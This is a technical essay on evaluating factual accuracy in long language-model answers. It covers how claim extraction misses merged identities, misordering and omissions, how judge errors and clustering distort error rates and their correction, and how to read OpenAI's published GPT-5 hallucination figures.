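In some of these examples, extraction removes the error. An extractor that lists claims separately can drop the words that connect them, such as "then", "because" and "so". The merged biography and the contradiction pass because the judge can check each claim against a different source. When an answer omits a fact, there is no claim about it to extract.

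*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no rule guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even a split that preserves truth can lose what a reader would infer from the original wording.

### True facts about different people

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person, with an average of 4.6 people per name. For each name, a search returned five short Wikipedia passages, often about different people, and language models wrote a biography from them. One biography of John Hemming combined facts about three men but read as if they were one person. Every claim had support somewhere in Wikipedia, so the FActScore was 100%. When all the claims had to fit the same man, the score was 71%.

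Chiang and Lee call this stricter score D-FActScore. To calculate it, an annotator reads the biography without using outside knowledge and groups the claims by the person they seem to describe. The annotator then finds the Wikipedia article that best fits each group and checks every claim in the group against that article alone. If eight claims in a group fit the swimmer and two fit the football coach, the two about the coach count as wrong.

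Three annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would recognise, per biography | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama 2's error rate rises from 5.2% to 21.6%, and it falls behind Tulu 2. Llama 2 was good at copying sentences from the passages, so nearly every claim it made was true of some person. Tulu 2 copied less faithfully but was better at distinguishing between people. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made it clear that they were different.

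Every name in the test was ambiguous, so these gaps would be much smaller for ordinary biographies. The annotators in the original FActScore study would have caught most of these errors, because they checked each biography against one person's article. A judge that searches the web separately for each claim doesn't have this protection.

An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to group the claims, ranked the three models in the same order but was too lenient. It found errors in about 14% of Llama 2's claims, compared with the annotators' 22%. Grouping claims by person also doesn't help detect false causal links. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but D-FActScore doesn't check whether one causes the other.

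### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether judges notice when a text tells true events in the wrong order. In their opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If the text puts the outing first, the same events suggest that Amy provoked the violence.

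The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 source texts, all television transcripts or book passages, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after the previous ones. Each source has four false summaries, with 80% to 90% of event pairs reversed in the most reordered and 5% to 15% in the least. Annotators reviewed 200 of the false summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

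The results below show the chance that a method scores a correct summary above a false one, so guessing gives 50%:

| Method | Most reordered | Least reordered | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, one sentence at a time | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

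FActScore does no better than guessing, although the GPT-4o mini model it uses reaches 64.2% when given the whole summary. Splitting the text evidently removes information the model needs.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' remedy. It separates events ("Dr. Lin resigned") from descriptions ("octopuses have three hearts") and checks each against the source. It then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source:

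$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is the share of event pairs in the right order.

Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, each correct on its own. The eight events form 28 pairs. If seven pairs are in the wrong order, $S_{EO}$ is 0.75 and DoveScore is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.80$. Checking each claim separately gives 1.00. But if one pair is reversed, DoveScore is 0.97, even if that pair determines who was to blame. This may be one reason DoveScore does little better than guessing on the least reordered summaries.

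DoveScore averages only one point higher than the same model reading the whole summary, so its main advantage is that it shows which events are out of order. The test didn't include the strongest models of the time, and current ones may do considerably better with either method.

### Correct claims that lose their context

Conversely, a judge sometimes rejects a correct claim because the extractor cut it from its context, as with the podcast guest John Smith, who supported regulation only for electric vehicles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, measured how often extracted claims lose context. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 prompts and judged 12.7% of them incomplete, about three per answer. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, and 38% contained an ambiguous reference. For example, one answer said the price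 of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more if people stopped wanting it for jewellery, but SAFE's claim left out the condition.

The annotators also found an average of 1.2 missing claims per answer, each about a cause, a condition or the order of events. The same extractor can therefore raise the measured error rate by removing a condition that a claim needs to be true, and lower it by leaving out a false causal claim.

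### Checking the relations between claims

One remedy is to state each relation as a claim that the judge can check. VeriFact uses three language models to look for lost conditions and missing relations. It then rewrites the incomplete claims and adds claims for the missing relations, such as "the Titanic sank because it was the largest ship in the world", which a judge would reject. This step reduced the number of missing relations by 37%, but many remained.

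Newer extractors include similar steps. Magomere and colleagues prompted the model to list causes, time order, comparisons and negations before splitting a sentence. The extraction step in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores relations of time, cause and comparison that were lost in the split.

This remedy works best when the text states the relation. It is harder to apply when the reader has to infer the relation, as in the story about Amy, where the order of the sentences suggests the cause. The number of possible relations also grows quickly with the number of claims; 20 claims form 190 pairs. An evaluator can limit the work by checking only the pairs that the text connects and those that concern the same person or quantity.

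### Checking for required facts

Checking relations doesn't reveal that an answer has left out a warning. To catch the omission, the judge needs a list of facts the answer should contain. F1@K doesn't provide one, because its recall counts only supported claims.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of using a reference answer. One test used 200 questions with several correct answers each, taken from a collection called ASQA. Zhang made incomplete answers by keeping half of the items in each reference, so every claim was correct but something was missing. The judge had to label these answers "partially supported", and the table shows how often it did:

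| What the judge did | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked each claim in the answer | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Judged the answer as a whole | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Checked claims in both directions | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Checked whether the answer covered each reference claim | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

When a judge splits only the answer into claims, those claims don't show what the answer leaves out. Checking in both directions was less accurate than checking coverage alone, so giving a judge more to do in one step doesn't necessarily help. The ranking was different for common misconceptions, where the fault is a false statement, and claim checking was at least as accurate as whole-answer judgment with all four models that Zhang tried.

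An incomplete answer isn't always misleading, though. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that the coverage check counted as incomplete. One of the nine gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but not the date Congress passed it. By these labels, the coverage check was the least accurate of the three methods compared, although only by a few answers. It also rejected most of the full answers that two language models wrote to 50 of the questions. Some of those answers probably were incomplete, but requiring an answer to cover everything in a reference is clearly too strict for many purposes.

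The list should therefore contain only facts whose absence would mislead the reader. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews that mislead by omission, applies a similar idea. It keeps stories that readers can't properly understand without knowing why something happened or how it may develop, and leaves out simple announcements of dates and places.

The facts on the list also shouldn't all count equally. VeriFact's benchmark uses lists of roughly 65 to 70 facts. If the warning about warfarin were one of 70, leaving it out would lower recall by only 1.4 percentage points. For medical advice, it makes more sense to treat a missing warning as a major error, whatever the recall.

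Someone also has to write the list and keep it up to date. In *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026) had a program calculate the required facts from a live database each time they tested an AI agent. Over 53 cases, the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts then had a correlation of 0.43 with those of experts, compared with 0.33 when the judge used a written reference answer. The match was still far from perfect, and the method works only when a program can calculate the answer.

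### Judging the answer as a whole

A judge that reads the whole answer could in principle notice any of the errors in the table at the start of this section. The main argument against relying on one is that it can miss a small error in a long text.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted one fault in each of 200 research reports or answers. A judge scored the original and altered versions separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 38.0% of cases when it scored the whole text and 55.3% when it scored individual passages. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 32.5% and 56.9%. Ties counted as failures, so a result below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Scoring passages is easier because the judge is shown the altered text directly. Scoring the whole text worked better for at least one kind of fault, straying from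 the topic.

Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026), in *Trust Before Fusion*, scored answers both ways. Their QIMG-7 benchmark has 110 questions and gives the answering system text and images that may contain planted falsehoods. A judge compared each answer with reliable evidence and gave the whole answer a score from 0 to 1. For 25 of the questions, the researchers also split the answers into claims and scored each one. Three of the systems scored as follows:

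| Answering system | Reliable text: whole answer | Reliable text: claims | False text: whole answer | False text: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all the text and images it receives | 0.908 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.504 |
| Uses only the model's own knowledge | 0.768 | 0.787 | 0.765 | 0.798 |
| Chooses which source to trust | 0.881 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.796 |

The two methods lead to the same conclusions about these systems. Small differences between their results mean little, because the methods cover different numbers of questions and treat uncertain verdicts differently. Eletter and colleagues warn that whole-answer scoring can hide local errors. These averages show no sign of that, but the answers were only three to six sentences long, so an error was unlikely to go unnoticed.

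In one case, the whole-answer judge gave full marks to a biography of the lottery winner William Post, even though it gave the wrong date of birth and made other mistakes. A claim check would at least have required a separate verdict on the date.

People have similar difficulties. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, annotators' overall ratings agreed only slightly more than chance (0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement on individual sections was no better, at 0.15, so dividing the text doesn't by itself make the judgments reliable.

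### When to use both

Checking individual claims is usually enough for a list of birth dates or boiling points, because readers use each fact separately. An evaluation also needs to judge the answer as a whole when readers will rely on it that way, as with medical or legal advice, explanations of causes, comparisons that end in a recommendation, and reports that combine many sources. The same is true of a biography if several people share the subject's name.

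The whole-answer judge should get specific questions, such as whether all the facts are about the same person, whether any two claims conflict, whether the conclusion follows, and whether a required warning is missing. In *Time to REFLECT*, asking for scores on separate aspects of a report instead of one overall score raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on whole texts from 12.5% to 32.5%, but raised GPT-5.4's only from 32.0% to 38.0%.

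An answer-level error rate can include both wrong claims and errors that no single claim contains. Suppose an evaluator checks 100 answers and finds a wrong claim in 20 of them. In a separate check, the evaluator finds a misleading combination or omission in 10 answers, four of which also contain a wrong claim. The answer-level rate is then 26% instead of 20%. The claim-level rate can't include misleading combinations and omissions, because they aren't among the extracted claims. The evaluator can instead report the average number of these errors per answer alongside the claim-level rate.

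## Judge mistakes and sampling uncertainty

Even a good judge labels some claims wrongly, and an evaluation covers only a sample of the answers a system could write. Judge mistakes distort the answer-level rate most, because wrongly marking one correct claim as an error is enough to make a whole answer count as wrong. Sampling error is easiest to underestimate at the claim level, because thousands of claims may come from only a few hundred answers.

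### How false alarms add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of correct claims. An error-free answer with 20 claims passes only if the judge accepts all 20. If false alarms are independent, the chance of that is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. A system that never made a mistake in its 20-claim answers would therefore have a measured error rate of 3% at the claim level and 46% at the answer level.

The same judge would flag 26% of error-free answers with 10 claims and 70% of those with 40, so a concise system would look better than a detailed one even if neither made any errors. To flag no more than 5% of error-free answers with 20 claims, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%, or one in 390 correct claims.

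False alarms still inflate the answer-level error rate when the judge also misses some errors. Suppose one answer in five contains a single wrong claim, and the judge catches 80% of wrong claims. It then flags 89% of the flawed answers and 46% of the error-free ones, so the measured answer-level error rate is 54% instead of 20%. About two thirds of the flagged answers contain no error.

False alarms probably cluster within answers. If a search finds little about an obscure person, the judge may reject several correct claims in the same biography. Under the beta-binomial model from the section on why the two rates diverge, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 3% and a within-answer correlation of 0.2 would flag 21% of error-free 20-claim answers, compared with 46% if false alarms were independent. The effect on the claim-level rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a judge's average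 false-alarm rate alone how much the judge inflates the answer-level rate.

Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helps less than combining the same number of independent judgments would. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. On one test, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes on the same items.

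### Correcting the claim-level rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that it marks as wrong. Its specificity is the share of correct claims that it accepts, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. (Papers that estimate accuracy instead of error rates often use the two terms the other way round.) If $\pi$ is the true error rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the judge will on average report a rate of

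$$p = \pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% checks 1,000 claims, of which 40 are wrong. It flags 32 of the wrong claims and about 29 of the 960 correct ones. The observed error rate is therefore 6.1%, although the true rate is 4%, and nearly half of the flags are false alarms.

Solving the equation for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

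$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.0608 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = 0.04$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects the observed rate for judge mistakes by subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate, then dividing the result by the judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate.

The raw rate can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true error rate at which missed errors and false alarms balance. For this judge, it is about 13%. The raw rate is too low above that point, where missed errors outnumber false alarms, and too high below it. Judges like this one therefore made early systems look better than they were and make accurate systems look worse. They also understate progress. If a system halved its true error rate from 4% to 2%, its raw rate would fall only from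 6.1% to 4.5%.

### Why the correction becomes unstable

When errors are rare, nearly all claims are correct, so a small mistake in the estimated specificity changes the corrected error rate a lot. Suppose the evaluator estimates specificity from 200 claims hand-checked as correct. If the judge accepts 194 of them, the corrected rate is 4.0%. If it happens to accept 196, the corrected rate is 5.2%. With 192 it is 2.7%, and with 187 it is below zero.

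The approximate standard error shows where the uncertainty comes from:

$$SE(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 Sp(1-Sp)}{m_c} + \frac{\pi^2 Se(1-Se)}{m_w}}$$

$n$ is the number of claims the judge checked, and $m_c$ and $m_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong claims that people also checked. With 200 correct claims, the middle term alone contributes a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, on a rate of 4%. Reducing that to 0.5 points would take about 1,800 correct claims. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less, contributing only about 0.3 points with 50 wrong claims. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the human checks between correct and wrong claims, which for this judge gives roughly one wrong claim for every six correct ones.

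When a judge is weak, the Rogan-Gladen denominator is small, which widens the intervals. Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated a judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives.

Published evaluations show two ways that correcting an error rate for judge mistakes can fail. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether AI recommenders invent items that aren't in a catalogue. Three of its four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because specificity was estimated from only three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula can't recover errors when the judge flags none, so it returned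 zero or less.

### Why the answer-level rate needs its own check

*Catching One in Five* also points out that sensitivity has to describe the same unit as the rate it corrects. The judge in the example has a specificity of 97% for claims but only 54% for error-free answers with 20 claims. It would be 74% for answers with 10 claims, or 79% for answers with 20 claims if false alarms clustered as described above. Calculating the answer-level figure from the claim-level one requires knowing how the judge's mistakes cluster, so people have to check whole answers.

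Once reviewers have checked a random sample of answers to estimate the judge's specificity, the Rogan-Gladen correction may not be worth using. Suppose they check 125 answers and find 100 error-free and 25 flawed, an error rate of 20% with a standard error of 3.6 points. If the evaluator estimated specificity from those 100 error-free answers and used it to correct the judge's answer-level rate, the uncertainty in specificity alone would give a standard error of about 9 points. The evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and report the reviewers' 20%.

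### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sources more carefully. People check a random sample of the claims that the judge has labelled. The evaluator measures how far the judge's rate is from theirs on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on all claims:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{PPI}} = p_{\text{all}} - (p_{\text{sample}} - \pi_{\text{sample}})$$

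Suppose the judge flags 6.5% of all claims. In the sample, it flags 6.1% and people find 4.0% wrong. The judge is 2.1 points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 4.4%. A later version, PPI++, starts from the human figure and uses the judge only as far as its quality justifies:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{PPI++}} = \pi_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ is close to 1 for an excellent judge and 0 for a useless one, provided the judge has labelled far more claims than people have. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 4.2%.

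The variance formulas that Chen and colleagues give make it possible to compare the methods. Suppose people check 1,000 random claims, the judge checks an unlimited number, and claims are independent. At a true error rate of 4%, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.62 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 points |
| PPI | 0.60 points |
| PPI++ | 0.48 points |

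Rogan-Gladen is less precise here than human labels alone. Under a condition that Lee and colleagues derive, this judge would need a specificity above about 98% for the correction to be more precise. They tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none met the condition, although one did on an easier test. In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone, and here it improves precision as much as about 66% more hand-checking would. The gain is much smaller at the answer level. In the earlier example, where the true answer-level rate was 20%, PPI++ would lower the standard error by only about 6%, because the judge raises so many false alarms.

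Unlike PPI, the Rogan-Gladen correction works even when the error rate in the hand-checked sample differs from that of the other claims by more than chance, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend it when the hand-checked sample is older or comes from a different mix of questions. With a fresh random sample, PPI++ is the better choice.

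When comparing two systems, it is risky to assume that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with sensitivity and specificity from a single labelled set put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well away from zero. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and the correction formula magnified the difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model ranked them correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, at about 15 points, so no method is safe with a judge this poor.

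### Why claims from one answer count for less

Suppose an evaluator checks 200 answers with 15 claims each and finds that 5% of the 3,000 claims are wrong. The usual formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 3000}$, or 0.40 percentage points. This formula assumes that the claims are independent, but wrong claims cluster within answers, so the fifteenth claim in an answer about an obscure person adds less information than a claim from a new answer.

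The design effect measures how much this increases the variance. Survey statisticians have used it since the 1960s for interviews with several people from one neighbourhood, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts by the same person. With $m$ claims per answer and a within-answer correlation of $\rho$,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

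With 15 claims per answer and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is 3.8. The 3,000 claims therefore give about as much precision as 790 independent ones, and the standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt{3.8}$ to 0.78 percentage points. The 95% interval is then roughly 3.5% to 6.5%, rather than the 4.2% to 5.8% calculated by treating the claims as independent.

The design effect is only an approximation when answers differ in length. A clustered standard error avoids having to estimate $\rho$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula, which for a pooled claim-level rate $\hat{p}$ is very nearly

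$$SE = \frac{1}{\sum_i n_i}\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i - \hat{p}\,n_i)^2}$$

The term in brackets is the number of wrong claims in answer $i$ minus the number expected from its length. In the earlier example of 100 answers with 20 claims each, ten answers contained most of the errors, and the claim-level rate was 7%. The usual formula gives this rate a standard error of 0.57 percentage points, and the clustered formula gives 1.45. The per-answer average and the answer-level rate don't need this adjustment if each answer is to a different question, because each answer already counts as one observation.

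Miller found that clustered standard errors for Anthropic models were 1.1 to 3 times the usual ones on three question sets. If a system answers the same question several times, the question is the cluster. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and treated every response as independent, which made its published intervals about 2.3 times too narrow.

Clustering can also make a ranking less certain. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found too little data to separate the systems in four of nine pairs that were adjacent in the ranking. Accounting for clustering raised this to six pairs. It also raised the number of questions needed to separate the fourth- and fifth-placed systems from 432 to 13,621.

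### Resampling whole answers

A bootstrap gives intervals for both error rates at once, without a formula for each:

1. Draw as many answers as the evaluation contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each answer brings all its claims and verdicts.
2. Calculate the claim-level and answer-level rates for this new set.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each rate.

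Resampling single claims or responses instead of whole prompts would give intervals that are too narrow. *Who Gets Named* (2026) had 20 responses to each prompt, and resampling responses there understated the width of the intervals by about a third. To compare two systems on the same questions, the evaluator should resample questions and keep both systems' answers to each question together. Some questions are hard for both systems, and keeping the answers paired removes that shared variation from the difference.

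The bootstrap can also account for judge mistakes. An interval that reflects only which answers were sampled can be narrow and still miss the true rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled 82 papers 10,000 times, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to each result.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using confidence intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. If 100 answers contain no errors, both that method and the bootstrap give an interval from 0% to 0%. But a system with errors in 3% of its answers would produce such a sample about one time in 20. An exact binomial interval would extend above 0%.

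### What the 2026 reproducibility study found

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a test of five methods for training models to be more factual. They rebuilt each method in its original setup, then applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results the same way. They couldn't fully reproduce the published results of any method. In the common test of long answers, only one significant gain didn't come from extremely short answers. It was a gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, measured after the researchers removed irrelevant claims.

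They also changed parts of the scoring while leaving the models' answers alone:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Running the same extraction and scoring again | Identical claim lists for fewer than half of the answers |
| Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Share of supported claims about 20 points lower for methods that write long answers, and a different ranking |
| Basing $K$ on a different group of models | F1@K changed by more than 0.1 |
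| Using another judge for short answers | Up to a third of the labels on one test changed |

The choice of $K$, the evidence source and the judge each affected scores more than any training method did. Switching from web search to Wikipedia is the most worrying change for rankings, because it moved two methods from below the untrained model to above it. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search supported, so many of the additional "errors" were probably facts that the person's article didn't mention.

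Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where their labels matched, they agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If the same shares held for the untrained model's biographies, its claim-level error rate would fall from about 57% to about 38%. This estimate is rough because the audit left out claims on which the two researchers disagreed and included equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims. Still, it suggests that VeriScore overstates error rates considerably, at least for this small model.

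### Rankings and absolute rates

A pipeline can rank systems reliably and still give the wrong error rate for all of them. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, the observed claim-level error rate rises with the true rate, so the ranking is correct apart from sampling error. Ranking systems by answer-level error rate also requires their answers to be similar in length, because a judge raises more false alarms on longer answers.

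Results from Wan and colleagues show how far absolute scores can differ. They ran five pipelines on the same 400 answers, for which human annotations gave an F1@K′ of 0.792:

| Pipeline | Score |
|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 |
| ExpertQA | 0.919 |
| SAFE | 0.960 |
| FacTool | 0.987 |

Like the claim counts, this comparison favors FaStfact. Even so, scores of 0.899 and 0.987 for the same answers can't both be accurate. Either pipeline might still rank a set of systems correctly.

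Amatya and colleagues found a similar offset when they tested one of the methods, FactAlign, on a version of the LongFact questions regenerated in 2026. The same model's scores differed by about 19 points between the 2024 and 2026 versions. Because they scored the trained and untrained models together, they could still measure a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.2.

Evaluators can test whether a ranking is stable by changing the judge or the evidence source. The error rates can still be wrong when the ranking is stable, because two judges may share the same fault. Establishing the absolute rates requires a human check.

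### A validation procedure

Suppose a system wrote 1,000 answers with 20 claims each, and the judge flagged 6.1% of the claims. Estimating the claim-level and answer-level error rates requires different samples.

For the answer-level rate, reviewers should check whole answers chosen at random. They should read the answers themselves, not just the extracted claims, so that they can find errors the extractor missed. The 95% margin of error depends on how many answers they check:

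| Answers checked | Rate near 50% | Rate near 20% | Rate near 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points | ±4 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±6 points | ±3 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±4 points | ±2 points |

About 200 answers is a sensible minimum for a published error rate, and 400 if the rate is low or the systems being compared have similar rates. Reviewers can save time by starting with the flagged claims and stopping as soon as they confirm one error, because the answer already counts as wrong. They have to check every claim in answers where they find no error.

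For the claim-level rate, it is better to spread the checking over many answers. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested this on television news, where video frames from one broadcast resemble each other much as claims from one answer do. When people labelled 5% of the frames, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the error compared with spreading the labels across all broadcasts. The analysis also has to allow for clustering, because in the same study ordinary PPI++ intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 25% to 54% of the time.

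The evaluator should sample flagged and unflagged claims separately. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about 61 flagged ones. Suppose reviewers instead check 200 flagged claims and 800 unflagged ones, confirm 105 of the flagged claims as wrong, and find 7 errors among the unflagged ones. Each group then counts according to its share of all claims:

$$6.1\% \times \frac{105}{200} + 93.9\% \times \frac{7}{800} = 3.2\% + 0.8\% = 4.0\%$$

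If the claims are spread widely enough to be nearly independent, the standard error is about 0.37 points, compared with 0.62 for 1,000 claims chosen at random. Most of the checked claims are unflagged because a few missed errors among them represent many in the full set. Estimating sensitivity requires the same weights. The judge flagged 105 of the 112 wrong claims in the sample, or 94%, but that share is inflated because flagged claims are over-represented. The weighted estimate is 80%.

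Drawing claims at random within each group is enough. Amatya and colleagues took at most one claim from each answer. This limits clustering but under-represents answers with many flagged claims unless the analysis corrects for it.

Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or know which group a claim comes from. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form showed the verdict, which may have biased the labels towards it. Two people should label each claim independently and settle disagreements by looking for more evidence, since the two annotators in the 2026 study agreed on only 78% of claims.

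Comparing systems requires a hand-checked sample from each one, as Fiedler's biology example shows. The published result should include the raw and corrected rates, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, and the number of answers and claims people checked. As Fiedler recommends, it should also state whether the interval accounts for the sampling of answers, the judge's mistakes or both.

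## Published results and how to read them

OpenAI has published error rates for long answers from several of its main models since GPT-5 in August 2025. The figures don't form a single series because OpenAI has changed the prompts, the definition of an error and whether it measures errors by claim or by answer. Anthropic, Google and independent researchers mostly measure other things.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

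The GPT-5 figures are unusually informative because they include answer length. OpenAI reports the first three numbers below for each model, measured with web browsing on and using prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Answers with any error, if independent |
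|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 | 66% |

The first two are reasoning models, and the other two are faster models for everyday use. For gpt-5-thinking, an average answer contains 7.2 correct claims, which make up 95.5% of its claims, so it contains about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent and answers equally long, 29% of its answers would contain at least one error, six times the published 4.8%.

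Severity could explain the whole gap, because the 4.8% covers only major errors. If errors are independent and about one wrong claim in seven is major, 4.8% of answers would contain a major error. Clustering could explain the gap on its own only if every wrong claim were in the same 4.8% of answers, and those answers would each have seven wrong claims out of seven or eight. The explanation is probably a mixture of the two. The share of answers with any error could be anywhere from 4.8% to 34%, with 34% being the share if no answer had more than one. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing either the share of answers with any error or the share of claims with a major one.

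The same uncertainty affects the improvement over o3. OpenAI reports a 65% lower claim-level rate and 78% fewer answers with a major error. The answer-level rate usually falls by less than the claim-level rate, but here it fell by more. If major errors had stayed the same share of all errors, and errors were independent, the answer-level rate would have fallen from 22.0% to about 7%. It fell to 4.8%, so major errors either became a smaller share of all errors or became more concentrated in a few answers.

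Of the two older models, o3 has a slightly lower claim-level error rate than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher answer-level rate (22.0% against 20.6%). It also wrote about one more claim per answer. The differences are small and the chart has no error bars, so neither ranking is certain.

Length also matters when comparing gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. Answers from gpt-5-main contained 6.5 claims on average, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o. If errors were independent, this difference alone would have lowered the answer-level error rate from GPT-4o's 20.6% to about 17.5%, roughly a third of the drop to gpt-5-main's 11.6%. The gpt-5-main answers contained fewer errors, but also 13% fewer correct claims per answer.

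Press coverage soon confused claim-level and answer-level error rates. A news article, *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), correctly reported that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, then concluded that roughly one response in ten could contain hallucinations. The published share of gpt-5-main responses with a major error was higher, at 11.6%, and the share with any error could have been close to half.

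### Three hallucination rates for one model

OpenAI's GPT-5 card contains two more sets of results called "hallucination rate". The chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows claim-level rates on three public sets of long-answer prompts. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking gets about 1% or less of its claims wrong on each set. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its rate without web access is 40%.

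The 1% and the 4.5% are both claim-level error rates with browsing on, but the prompts and grading procedures differ. The public sets contain requests for biographies and for explanations of people, places and concepts, which are easy to look up, while real conversations include questions with no obvious page to consult. If a company published only the public test results, this model's reported error rate would be less than a quarter of its rate on typical prompts.

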